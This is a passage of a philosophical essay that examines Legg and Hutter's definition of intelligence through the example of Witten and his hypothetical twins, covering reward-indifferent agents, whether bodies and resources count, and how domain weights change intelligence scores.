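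These theories offer possible meanings of "ability" that the dilemma about Witten left out, but they don't change the result. Under all of them, Witten is unable to run at world-class speed, and whether he could have been a great novelist depends on facts about him that nobody knows.

### Agents that ignore rewards

Legg and Hutter's mathematics doesn't include trying or wanting. An agent's score is hypothetical, in that it covers environments the agent will never meet, but it depends on how the agent would behave there with whatever motivation it has. On the conditional reading, ability depends instead on how the agent would behave if it wanted to succeed. The two give the same result for an agent that always pursues reward, as Legg and Hutter assume theirs does, but can give very different results for a bored human being.

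This difference came up in the comments under *AGI safety from first principles*, a report by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo had rephrased Legg and Hutter's definition in terms of cognitive tasks. A reader thought this changed the meaning and gave the example of a child doing Raven's Progressive Matrices "without particular interest or inclination to do so". (In this test, the child picks the shape that continues a sequence.) Such a child could do well at the task without achieving any goal of their own, or do badly out of boredom without failing at one.

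Ngo answered that he had only wanted a more accessible wording. He pointed out that in the original framework the reward builds a goal into every environment, so "task" is an accurate description, and he didn't see what the example was meant to show. The reader hadn't known about the role of reward and became less sure that they disagreed. But the reader still thought of human intelligence as a cluster of related traits, such as pattern recognition and working memory, whereas Legg and Hutter's definition depends only on outcomes. Ngo agreed that a definition based on cognitive processes such as planning and abstraction would be better.

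He is right about reward, since a tester who awards marks for right answers builds a goal into the test. But the child may still not want the marks, so his point doesn't answer the case of the child.

Alexander and Hutter (2021) showed in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* that, under certain conditions, an agent that ignores rewards has a universal intelligence of exactly zero.

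Legg and Hutter had let rewards range from 0 to 1. Alexander and Hutter also allow punishments, so that rewards range from −1 to 1. Every environment then has a mirror image, its "dual", which punishes whatever the original rewards and rewards whatever the original punishes. Every agent has a dual too, which behaves as the original agent would if it mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards. The proof has four steps:

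1. Replace both the agent and the environment with their duals. The same events occur with the same probabilities, except that every reward changes sign. The dual agent therefore earns exactly the negative of what the original agent earned.
2. It follows that an agent in a mirror-image environment earns the negative of what its dual earns in the original environment.
3. Assume that every environment has the same weight as its mirror image. Then, over all environments together, an agent and its dual have opposite scores. If π is the agent and π̄ its dual, Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π).
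4. An agent that ignores rewards behaves in the same way when they are reversed, so it is its own dual. Its score must equal the negative of itself, and the only such number is zero.

The Two Coins Game with fair coins illustrates this. A player who always guesses one head wins an average of 50 cents a round. In the mirror-image game, where a correct guess loses a dollar instead of winning one, the same player loses an average of 50 cents a round, which cancels the winnings. A player who responds to the payoffs will switch to guessing no heads in the mirror-image game and lose an average of only 25 cents a round. Over the two games, that player comes out an average of 25 cents ahead, minus any money lost while learning to switch.

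The assumption in step 3 needs some justification, because an environment's weight depends on the length of the shortest program that describes it, and that length depends on the programming language. Alexander and Hutter show how to modify a language so that an environment and its dual always get equal weight. Every program must begin with the keyword POS or NEG, and NEG reverses the rewards in the rest of the program. The shortest programs for an environment and its dual then have the same length.

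The result can fail if a different language is chosen. Alexander and Hutter point out that every agent could score above zero if one very simple environment, which gives every agent the maximum reward, dominated the total. Legg and Hutter's original version has no punishments, so nothing can cancel the rewards that an indifferent agent collects by luck. The zero therefore results from one reasonable way of setting up the measure, and the informal definition doesn't require it.

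Alexander and Hutter prefer the symmetric set-up because it gives no credit for luck. An agent that blindly repeats one action does well in some environments and equally badly in their mirror images, so it scores zero, which seems right. But the theorem also gives zero to any agent whose actions don't depend on rewards, even if they depend on everything else it observes. A mathematician who studies each environment, works out its laws and proves deep theorems about it, but ignores rewards, would therefore score the same as the agent that repeats one action.

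That does bring back, in an extreme form, the complaint that the definition treats a lack of interest as a lack of intelligence. It doesn't fully apply to Witten, since he presumably responds to rewards in most parts of life. The theorem doesn't give a score for an agent that pursues rewards in some environments and ignores them in others. Such an agent would miss only the rewards available in the environments that don't interest it.

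A defender might reply that a prize nobody wants isn't a reward, because Legg and Hutter's environment includes a person's own sense of what is good or bad. The reward in a sprinting environment would then have to be something that Witten wants and gets by running fast. He couldn't be indifferent to it, so a lack of interest would never lower his score. But his score would then be whatever he would achieve if he wanted to sprint, which is the conditional reading again. If reward is only a signal, like points on a screen, he can ignore it, and his score falls for reasons unrelated to his intellect. The formal definition is therefore ambiguous about "reward", as the informal one was about "ability".

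An agent that deliberately seeks punishment gets a negative score. Alexander and Hutter compare it to a person who answers every question wrong on a true-false IQ test. This is as hard as answering every question right, so one might charitably assume the errors were deliberate. Alexander and Hutter quote an earlier passage of the *Lesser Hippias*, where Socrates says that an ignorant person who wants to lie may tell the truth by accident, whereas a wise one "would always consistently lie". They suggest that the absolute value of Υ, which ignores the minus sign, is an equally valid measure.

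Taking the absolute value of the score would credit the ability of Plato's deliberately slow runner, but not that of the indifferent mathematician, whose score would still be zero. A tester can detect a pattern in the results of somebody who fails on purpose, but not in the results of somebody who doesn't care. In that respect, Legg and Hutter were right that the intelligence of an agent with no desire to act is unobservable, at least for a tester who looks only at rewards.

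### Counting only the goals a person has

Sternberg defines "successful intelligence" as the skill of achieving whatever you want in life, which is another way to avoid counting a lack of interest against someone. If Witten's goals are in physics, only his skill at achieving those goals counts. His being slow over 100 metres doesn't matter, and we don't have to guess how fast he might have been if he had cared about sprinting.

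Some people want very little, which is a difficulty here as it is for Patel's "your goals". Suppose a man wants only to drink tea in his garden every morning, and he always manages it. A mathematician spends forty years on one great problem and proves many important results along the way, but never solves it. If intelligence is success at one's own goals, the man in the garden is more intelligent. The mathematician could become as intelligent as him overnight by giving up mathematics and adopting his goal.

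Legg and Hutter describe an environment that matches the tea-drinker's situation. It is extremely complex, and an agent could hardly ever predict what it will observe next, but the agent always gets the maximum reward whatever it does, even if it does nothing. They conclude that a complex environment isn't necessarily difficult. A problem is difficult only if even its simplest good solution is complex. By that standard the tea-drinker's life contains hardly any difficult problems, so his perfect record is no evidence of intelligence.

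Sternberg could give more credit for harder goals. The mathematician would then score higher, as most people would expect. But the tea-drinker would now score low for having modest ambitions, even if he is brilliant, so his lack of interest in harder goals would again count against his intelligence.

Sternberg could also emphasise the word "skill". The tea-drinker has shown very little skill, but he may have a great deal more. On this interpretation, "whatever you want" covers the goals a person might come to have as well as the ones they have now, so an intelligent person is someone who would be good at getting whatever they wanted. It then no longer matters that the tea-drinker's actual wishes are easy to satisfy. This also makes Sternberg's definition a version of the conditional reading. Because he expressly includes becoming a very good basketball player among the possible goals, a person's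 height and speed would affect how intelligent they are, whether or not they had ever wanted to play.

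## The reply that the body is not part of intelligence

Even on the conditional reading, the definition taken literally makes the twin with a champion's legs more intelligent than Witten. A defender can avoid this result by counting only what the mind contributes to success. Fast legs would then be like a fast car, which gets the driver there sooner without making them more intelligent.

### McCarthy's narrower definition

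*What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), a question-and-answer article for laypeople, defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Sprinting 100 metres takes a great deal of muscle and some information processing, such as reacting to the gun and timing each stride. McCarthy's definition includes only the information processing.

People who test intelligence have long done much the same. Legg and Hutter recount that Francis Galton's early tests covered reaction times, hearing and physical coordination, and that Binet replaced them with more complex mental tasks. Later testers treated bodily differences as a source of error. Wechsler thought Binet's tests were unfair to deaf people, and even poor eyesight can distort written test results. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so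 a tester who shows them only pictures may underrate them. These corrections make sense only if a body can hide its owner's intelligence. In this respect, McCarthy's wording is closer to ordinary usage than Legg and Hutter's.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thought that the difficult word in McCarthy's definition was "goals". In *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016), he asked whether a thermostat has a goal. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he answered that this depends partly on the observer. Someone living in the house can best understand the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms at a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it should think about its parts. In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020), Sutton added a clause to the definition, saying that a system achieves goals if it is more useful to understand it through its outcomes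 than through its mechanisms.

Sutton's clause gives the defender some support, although it is about which systems have goals rather than which parts of a person count as intelligent. Knowing what Witten wants helps predict whether he will enter a race, but knowing about his muscles and joints helps far more in predicting his top speed.

### Same body, different decisions

Legg and Hutter's mathematics already allows for this separation, although their one-sentence definition doesn't mention it. The agent only sends symbols from a fixed list, such as "left", "right", "up" or "down", and the environment determines what happens next. One agent can't send a symbol more forcefully than another. If Witten's brain signals "push off" and his legs respond feebly, the weakness of his legs is part of the environment. Researchers in reinforcement learning also usually treat an animal's muscles and skeleton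 as part of its environment.

If the body is part of the environment, Witten and his twin are the same agent in two environments. Universal intelligence covers environments with slow legs and with fast ones, so the two men have the same score. The faster twin is a counterexample to the informal definition but not to the formal measure.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works for a single race. Suppose Witten's body would run 100 metres in 17.0 seconds now, and in 15.0 seconds with the best possible choices about how to start, stride and pace himself. A champion runs it in 9.8 seconds. The gap between Witten and the champion is 7.2 seconds, but only 2.0 of those could be due to Witten's decisions. The other 5.2 seconds would remain even if a perfect decision-maker were in charge of his legs. (Years of training would change the legs themselves, and how far they could do so is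 a separate question.)

The test behind this calculation is to hold the body fixed and compare decision-makers. If one of them gets better results, the difference is due to its decisions. A difference in results that comes only from having different bodies is not evidence about intelligence.

But the answer depends on which body the tester holds fixed. The next table adds another invented number, the time the champion's body would run if Witten made the choices, on the assumption that the champion already makes the best possible choices.

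| Who makes the choices | Witten's body | The champion's body |
|---|---|---|
| Witten | 17.0 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| The best possible decision-maker | 15.0 seconds | 9.8 seconds |

Witten's choices add 2.0 seconds in his own body but only 1.0 second in the champion's, so the "computational part" of a performance is not a fixed amount. The conclusion about sprinting still holds, because the body accounts for at least 5.2 of the 7.2 seconds in either case.

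Changing the body could change which decision-maker does better. A champion's habits suit powerful legs, and the same habits might injure a man in his seventies. A fair comparison would have to cover many bodies and give each decision-maker time to get used to them. Universal intelligence does this in principle, since the computable environments include every kind of body. Nobody can move a mind from one body to another, so the test is a thought experiment.

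The test also gives a sensible answer for Chen's example of an ordinary person sitting in a superhuman robot. Anyone else in the same seat would have the same strength and speed, so the robot adds nothing to its operator's intelligence.

### Money, charisma and strength

A body is only one of many things that help people succeed. In *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources*, a blog post about Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions, MichaelA repeats the objection about a large gift of money, using a billion dollars. The post also applies the objection to physical strength, attractiveness, charisma and powerful friends, none of which people usually call intelligence.

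A commenter replied that having a billion dollars is a fact about the state of the world. Legg and Hutter's measure excludes it, because the only thing an agent brings to every environment is its ability to reason. The commenter suspected that MichaelA was confusing power, the ability to achieve many goals in one fixed environment, with intelligence, the ability to do well across a wide range of environments.

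One of MichaelA's two answers was that a billion dollars would have helped almost anyone, in any job and any country, between 1900 and 2020, which is a wide range by ordinary standards. Knowing when each American president was born and died is useful in far fewer situations, yet people typically count factual knowledge as part of intelligence. So how widely something helps is a poor guide to whether it is intelligence.

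MichaelA also answered that money may belong to the environment, but strength and charisma seem to belong to the person. All human abilities, including intelligence, come from our physical bodies, so it isn't obvious why some should count as part of the agent and others as part of its environment.

The commenter answered that Legg and Hutter are evaluating learning algorithms. One algorithm can be more charismatic than another, because it has better social skills built in or learns them faster, but it makes no sense to call an algorithm physically stronger. MichaelA agreed that the definition works on that assumption, but noted that Legg and Hutter's collection presents the definition without it. Neither thought the omission very important. The commenter also granted that the boundary gets "fuzzier" once an agent is part of the world it acts on.

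The commenter is right about the formal measure, which treats strength as part of the environment. But MichaelA is right about the one-sentence definition, because people who see only that sentence, as Patel's readers did, can't know this.

The fixed-body test helps separate the part of charisma that comes from a person's face, voice and reputation from the part that comes from knowing what to say. If two people spoke to the same audience with the same face and voice, and one persuaded more listeners, the difference would be due to their decisions. The test also discounts a person's money and friends, but it still counts how well they invest the money and whether they ask their friends for the right favours.

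Holding resources fixed has an advantage over dividing by them, which is what *playing taboo with intelligence* proposes. A tester who gives everybody the same resources doesn't need a common unit for dollars, muscles and friends, which division requires and nobody has.

MichaelA also suggests that intelligence differs from other advantages because it helps an agent choose or develop plans that suit its values, as well as carry them out, while wealth and charisma mostly help only with carrying plans out. Someone who wants to do good but is going about it badly may change course if they become more intelligent, whereas a billion dollars may just help them "drive faster down a harmful path".

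This gives the right answer for the twins. Fast legs help a man who has decided to race, but they don't help him decide whether racing is worth his time or which race to enter. The distinction isn't perfect, because money can also improve plans by paying for advice and education. MichaelA says that money does this only indirectly, by first making the person more intelligent. Hiring an adviser is harder to describe that way, since it improves the client's plans without making the client more intelligent.

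### Stalin and the sources of power

Patel's examples of powerful politicians raise the same question about resources. He concedes that his own definition puts Stalin first, and then considers a narrower one, something like skill at handling abstract concepts and rotating shapes. But the most powerful people are not the best at that. He remarks that physicists are not running the world, and suspects that extreme power correlates even less with this sort of intelligence than with height.

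Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy mislead people about power because they are designed to reward strategic reasoning. In Patel's view, real power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate and that government gives him authority, not because his brain is better than everyone else's at getting results. Patel also points to Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Having many such inventors helped Britain build an empire, but it didn't make Trevithick powerful. Patel was arguing that an AI that is brilliant at science need not be good at gaining power.

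If Patel is right about where power comes from, his argument supports the definition he gave up. Authority and trust exist in other people's minds, so they are part of a leader's environment, as money is. To judge Stalin's intelligence, we would have to imagine other people in his position, with the same party, police and rivals, and ask how much better or worse they would have done. Nobody knows the answer, but we have no reason to expect that Stalin would have done better than everyone else in history.

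One of Patel's commenters made a related point by asking whether Trump would achieve his goals more effectively with 10 more IQ points, and whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. The comparison changes only the person's intelligence and keeps their other advantages the same. The commenter concluded that intelligence can strongly influence power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, because charisma, risk tolerance and the desire for power also matter.

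Others doubted that the extra points would help. One argued that they would have made Trump much worse at winning power, because televised politics favours instinct and a candidate who pauses to think looks weak. Another thought that with 30 more points he would never have wanted to be president. The second prediction is about his goals, not his ability, so it doesn't count against the definition on the conditional reading. The first is a real problem for the view that intelligence helps everywhere. It is a weaker objection to a definition that refers to a wide range of domains, since a trait can be a handicap on television and an advantage in most other places.

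Another reply is that the careers of powerful people prove very little about their intelligence, because history happened only once. With slightly different luck, another ambitious man might have led the Soviet Union. Legg and Hutter's measure uses expected success over many environments, so one enormous success in one country is weak evidence of a high score.

Another commenter questioned whether comparisons among humans are informative, and suggested comparing humans with lions. On this view, people differ so little in intelligence that other advantages decide who rules, but the gap between species is large enough for intelligence to decide. This is a good explanation of how intelligence could be very useful for gaining power without the cleverest people being in charge.

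The fixed-body test needs a starting date, and McCarthy's definition doesn't supply one. Stalin acquired his party apparatus partly through his own decisions, as many rich or well-connected people acquired their advantages. Giving everyone his position in 1930 leaves out whatever skill he used to reach it, while starting everyone from his childhood includes that skill but also decades of luck. The same problem applies to Witten's legs, which are partly a result of how he has spent his life.

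### How bodies can do some of the work

Supporters of embodied cognition object to separating a mind from its body at all. They argue that a body does more than carry out instructions, because it can solve part of a problem that the brain would otherwise have to solve.

A standard example, which the philosopher Andy Clark (2008) discusses, is the passive dynamic walker. This is a pair of mechanical legs with knees but no motor and no computer. On a gentle downward slope it walks with a fairly natural gait, because the lengths and weights of its parts make each leg swing forward at the right moment. A robot with badly designed legs would need sensors and constant calculation to do the same. Clark quotes a principle from the roboticists Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard, who hold that a good design shares out the task "between morphology, materials, control, and environment". (Morphology here means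 the shape of the body.)

Martin (2022) describes a similar disagreement within reinforcement learning. Some researchers treat the body as little more than a channel that carries sensations in and motor commands out. Others, including Martin, think the body contributes to the computation behind a decision, and that AI systems are limited because they can't use their bodies in this way.

The passive walker shows that the amount of calculation a task needs depends on the body, but not that the legs are intelligent. The walker can only walk down slopes, and few people would call it clever for that. McCarthy could say that good legs reduce the computational part of walking, much as a calm sea reduces the skill needed to sail.

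The argument is a stronger objection to comparing people by their achievements. A runner whose tendons return energy at the right moment may need less precise control than one whose tendons don't, so two runners with the same time could differ in skill. This is another reason to compare decision-makers in the same body, and the defender can accept it.

Cases in which people use their bodies or surroundings to think are harder to dismiss. A child counts on her fingers, and an adult does long multiplication on paper. If the paper is part of the environment, the adult's ability to multiply large numbers depends heavily on the environment. The defender can give everyone paper, but then has to decide which other aids to provide, and a calculator would hide the skill the test is meant to measure.

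### What skilled athletes know

The philosopher Jason Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer argue in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013) that a skilled movement combines knowledge of what to do with "motor acuity", the precision with which a person carries out the action they have selected. Practice improves both. Stanley and Krakauer think it is a mistake to see sport as mostly muscle and little thought, a view the fixed-body reply can also suggest.

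Stanley and Krakauer's main opponents rely on the case of H.M., a patient who could no longer retain new facts after a brain operation. He still got better at motor tasks over several sessions, without remembering that he had done them before. Many neuroscientists concluded that motor skill doesn't depend on knowing facts. Stanley and Krakauer reply that H.M. needed fresh instructions each time to begin the task. In their view, he improved his motor acuity but never acquired a skill, because a skilled person knows what to do without being told again.

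Stanley and Krakauer also argue that skill is under rational control. Aristotle observed that a skilled person can make mistakes on purpose, and the philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the example of a clown who trips and tumbles as clumsy people do, but deliberately and after much rehearsal. Plato's runner who loses on purpose is another example. Nobody can decide not to see a table in plain view, so Stanley and Krakauer don't regard ordinary perception as a skill. They conclude that there is no principled division between practical activities such as tennis and theoretical ones such as mathematics.

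Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport*, supports Stanley and Krakauer by observing that athletes need knowledge to maintain and improve a skill as well as to acquire it. Stanley and Krakauer themselves cite some evidence on the other side, from research by Sian Beilock and colleagues in which experts performed worse when they paid attention to each step of what they were doing. That result shows that conscious attention can interfere with performance, but not that the experts lacked knowledge, since people can use what they know without thinking about it.

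Van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, take an embodied view. They agree that skill and knowledge depend on each other, but object that Stanley and Krakauer treat knowledge as a hidden state that lies beneath the skill and directs it. Following the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, they think an expert's knowledge is the ability to respond well in real situations. A beginner starts with abstract instructions and gradually replaces them with a feel for the particular case.

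If van Dijk and Bongers are right, McCarthy's definition has a problem, because it assumes that an ability has a computational part that we can consider separately. This objection has less force against the fixed-body test, which compares results and needs no theory of hidden states. But the test does assume that one person's way of acting could be transferred to another body. On van Dijk and Bongers's view, a tennis player's skill fits her own body and the courts she plays on so closely that little of it might transfer.

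The dispute is far from settled. Najenson and Fresco (2021) argue in *The Role of Information in Knowledge-How* that both sides have trouble explaining why skilled movements vary between attempts and what people learn through practice.

None of this makes leg speed a form of intelligence. Stanley and Krakauer show that an athlete's knowledge deserves credit, and the fixed-body test counts it. If Witten doesn't know how to use starting blocks, the time he loses is part of the 2.0 seconds that better decisions could save. The 5.2 seconds due to his body don't come from a lack of knowledge or precision.

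Motor acuity is a harder case, because it depends largely on the nervous system, which processes information. Some philosophers call such processing intelligent. According to *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention*, Neil Levy holds that motor processes are intelligent when they adapt flexibly to disturbances, and Ellen Fridland holds that the motor control in a skill is "intelligent all the way down".

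Suppose Witten had another twin, with the same slow legs and the same gift for physics but much better coordination. This twin can juggle and hit a tennis ball cleanly. His brain computes better movements, so McCarthy's definition apparently makes him more intelligent than Witten. Most people would call him better coordinated, not more intelligent. McCarthy's wording removes the counterexample about legs but leaves one about coordination. This objection is weaker, because people are less sure that coordination has nothing to do with intelligence, and Levy and Fridland would say the two are related.

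### Where the agent ends

The coordinated twin shows that the reply depends on where the agent stops and the environment begins. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the facts alone cannot settle where that boundary lies. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and claim that whether a system has it always depends on choices the observer makes beforehand.

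One of those choices is where to draw the agent's boundary. Abel and colleagues repeat the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. For some activities it is natural to treat the stick as part of the person, and for others as an object in the world. Similarly, if a program uses a neural network to interpret what it observes, the agent could be the whole network or just its last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a result by Nan Jiang showing that important quantities change with the boundary, including which strategy counts as best.

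Abel and colleagues make a similar argument about goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves exactly as if its goal were 20 degrees, and a rock rolling downhill behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom. An observer needs some further principle, such as Dennett's test of usefulness, to dismiss these goals as meaningless. The argument is philosophical, without a formal proof, and it leaves open how agency is related to intelligence.

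For Witten, the boundary makes a large difference. The table compares him with three possible twins, each identical to him except for one advantage.

| Where the agent ends | Twin with faster legs | Twin with better coordination | Twin with a better memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the skin | More intelligent | More intelligent | More intelligent |
| Where the nerves meet the muscles | Equal | More intelligent | More intelligent |
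| Where choosing an action gives way to controlling the movement | Equal | Equal | More intelligent |
| Around the act of choosing, with memory outside | Equal | Equal | Equal |

Ordinary usage fits the third row best, but we know that only because we already have opinions about which twin is more intelligent. It would therefore be circular to draw the boundary there and then claim that the definition ranks the twins correctly.

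An independent rule would avoid the circularity. The usual rule in reinforcement learning is that anything the agent can't change at will belongs to the environment. That puts Witten's legs outside the agent, as the defender wants, but it also seems to put his memory outside, since nobody can decide to remember twice as much. Standard intelligence tests measure memory, and McCarthy thought that people's intellects differ in speed, short-term memory and the ability to form long-term memories. Applied strictly, then, the rule excludes too much, as in the bottom row of the table.

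McCarthy's word "computational" doesn't provide a complete rule either. Nerves help control how food moves through the gut, and nobody regards that as a sign of intelligence. McCarthy acknowledged the gap when he was asked for a definition that doesn't refer to human intelligence. He answered that "we cannot yet characterize in general what kinds of computational procedures" should be called intelligent. Legg and Hutter complain that defining intelligence as abstract thinking merely shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking, and a critic could say the same about McCarthy and computation.

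MichaelA's distinction between choosing plans and carrying them out comes closest to the third row, but we still have to decide what counts as a plan. A tennis player who shifts her weight before a serve may be choosing a plan or carrying one out, depending on how finely we describe the action.

So nobody has found a way to draw the agent's boundary exactly without already having some idea of what intelligence is. This is a weakness in McCarthy's definition if it is meant to explain intelligence to someone who has no idea of it, but it matters much less for the sprinting example. Legs count as part of the agent only if the boundary is the skin. That boundary implies that a physicist who loses a leg becomes less intelligent, which is a good reason to reject it. A person can be confident that this implication is wrong without knowing whether coordination or memory belongs to the agent.

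Excluding the body also creates a problem for anyone who, like Legg and Hutter, wants to judge agents purely by their results. An observer who sees only a runner's time can't tell how much of it is due to the legs. To find out, the observer would need either to know how the runner works internally or to see how the same mind performs in several different bodies. An engineer can easily run the same program in many robots, but we can only imagine putting a person's mind in another body.

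### Novels

This reply does not cover novel-writing. Even if Witten and a celebrated novelist had the same hands, desk and free time, their novels would differ almost as much.

McCarthy's definition counts only the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, which strengthens the novelist half of the objection. Most of Witten's shortfall in sprinting lies in his legs, but if he couldn't write a good novel even after trying seriously, nearly all of that shortfall would be computational. The defender would then have to admit that Witten is less intelligent than he would be if he could also write great fiction, and the remaining question would be how much less.

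## The reply that one weak domain does not decide the total

A defender of the definition can answer that being unable to write a good novel would make Witten only slightly less intelligent, because a person can do well across many domains while being hopeless at a few.

The defender has good reason to insist that "a wide range" doesn't mean "every domain", because nothing succeeds everywhere, and nobody would be intelligent if intelligence required it. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (February 2026) that almost all human plans would quickly fail in the deep sea, the middle of the sky or interstellar space. People also can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds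 It, Everyone Dies*, adds that people can't learn to play chess as well as the best programs, at least within the time limits of a game.

To say that one agent is more intelligent overall than another, we have to weigh its successes against its failures, because requiring it to do at least as well at everything would rank no agent above any other. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no agent does at least as well as another in all computable environments and better in some. Even a dull agent will do better than a clever one in some environment. For example, once the two agents choose different actions, an environment might give the maximum reward forever for the dull agent's choice and nothing for any other.

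### How universal intelligence adds up successes

Legg and Hutter's formula does this weighing:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent.
- μ is an environment, and Σ means that we add up the results over all computable environments.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V is always between 0 and 1.
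- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in binary digits or bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

Legg and Hutter illustrate complexity by comparing a string of a trillion zeros with a long random string. The zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them in a loop, while no short program can print a typical long random string.

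The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. A complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Somebody who answered 58 would seem perverse, and an agent that reasoned this way would do badly in simple environments.

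Because V is between 0 and 1, failure in one environment can lower an agent's total by at most 2^(−K(μ)). That limit is about one thousandth for an environment with a complexity of 10 bits, about one millionth for 20 bits, and less than one part in 10³⁰ for 100 bits. A hundred bits is roughly enough to store a dozen letters, and any program that simulated a runner, a track and a stopwatch would normally be far longer.

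Sprinting is a domain rather than a single environment, so being unable to sprint can lower a person's total score by at most the combined weight of all the environments that involve sprinting. The same goes for novel-writing. The weights of all environments sum to at most 1, so the defender's reply works only if each of these domains has a small share of that weight.

Sprinting still contributes a small share of the total, so under the informal definition, a twin of Witten who runs faster is slightly more intelligent than Witten. Only the reply about the body can remove this difference.

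### Deep Blue and human beings

Legg and Hutter applied the formula to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. It would earn a very high reward in the chess environment. But that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue would do badly in nearly all the others, so they conclude that its universal intelligence is "very low". They rank it below a crude learning program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation. The program takes that action nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise. It would be terrible at chess, but it can take advantage of simple patterns in many environments.

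Witten is not a specialist in this sense. Legg and Hutter contrast Deep Blue with Garry Kasparov, the world champion who played against it. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Witten could presumably also cope with new rules, an unfamiliar city or an unusual kind of puzzle.

Legg and Hutter are much less certain about people in general. They expect a person to find the pattern in extremely simple environments, but don't know how well people would do in more complex ones. Much of the human brain handles information from human senses and is therefore "quite specialised". They suggest that a person's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms, and that only experiments could settle this.

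Nobody can simply calculate the answer, because no program can compute K(μ) for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore describes Υ as "only a theoretical definition" that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

A defender who uses Υ on Witten's behalf faces a worse problem, because the weighting that makes sprinting negligible also makes theoretical physics negligible. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2009), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, points out that a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of an agent's score. A few lucky choices in simple environments can give a less intelligent agent a lead that a more intelligent one can never make up in difficult ones.

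One of Legg and Hutter's simple environments rewards the agent whenever it switches between "up" and "down". Witten would soon notice this, as would most adults. His advantage over other people would lie mainly in difficult environments, which have minuscule weights. His Υ score may therefore be almost the same as everyone else's, even though he was a good example because we judge him to be unusually intelligent.

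Hibbard questions whether simpler environments should get more weight. Occam's razor favours simple answers, but the environments in Υ are more like questions, and longer programs are harder questions. He suggests that longer programs arguably should get more weight, which would raise Witten's score. But the weights can't keep growing with complexity across all environments, because their sum would be infinite.

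Υ presumably gives more weight to mathematics than to fiction, because a program that checks proofs can be fairly short, while one that judges novels would have to include a description of human readers and their tastes. But hardly anyone who thinks Witten's intelligence doesn't depend on how well he writes fiction would give program length as the reason.

### A specialist and a generalist

The same method works for a short list of ordinary domains. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) observes that the formula still gives a measure of intelligence if we restrict it to a smaller set of environments. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a family of such measures, one for every choice of nonnegative weights, with Υ as the best-known example.

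Suppose a specialist and a generalist have the following scores, where 1 is the best possible. The numbers are invented, and the specialist's scores are not meant to estimate Witten's.

| Domain | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Physics | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Novel-writing | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Sprinting | 0.10 | 0.55 |

To get each person's total, we multiply every score by the weight of its domain and add up the results. The weights add up to 1.

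| Mathematics | Physics | Novels | Sprinting | Specialist's total | Generalist's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.57** | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.496 | **0.55** |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | **0.73** | 0.55 |

With equal weights, the specialist is slightly ahead despite sprinting very badly, which is consistent with the reply. A modest shift of weight towards novels and sprinting puts the generalist ahead, and leaving out sprinting gives the specialist a large lead. Their abilities are the same in every row. If mathematics and physics have equal weights, and so do novels and sprinting, the specialist leads whenever mathematics and physics together have more than about 47% of the total weight.

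Equal weights are not a neutral choice, because a person's total can depend on how we divide up the domains. If we count the 100, 200 and 400 metres as three domains, and both people get the same score in each as they did for sprinting, the specialist's total falls to 0.41. If we instead divide physics into three branches in the same way, it rises to 0.68. The generalist's total stays at 0.55 in both cases.

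Weakness at novel-writing alone is less of a threat to the specialist's lead. With sprinting off the list, novel-writing would need about 61% of the weight for the generalist to catch up. The greater risk is that the specialist may be equally weak in other intellectual fields, such as languages, politics or music. With equal weights and three such fields on the list, including novel-writing, the specialist is still just ahead, at 0.556. With four, the specialist's score falls to 0.513. Whether a weakness at novel-writing is likely to be isolated depends on how strongly different mental abilities correlate.

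### The objection returns as a question about weights

The reader of Patel's essay could restate the complaint. If the definition gives a sensible result for Witten only when physics has a large weight and sprinting a small one, what justifies those weights?

Legg and Hutter recognised this difficulty in ordinary intelligence tests. Different cultures value different mental abilities, so a test's result depends partly on which problems its designers include and how much each one counts. Legg and Hutter call this weighting problem "fundamental". Definitions based on how efficiently someone learns don't avoid it, because a tester still has to choose what the person is asked to learn.

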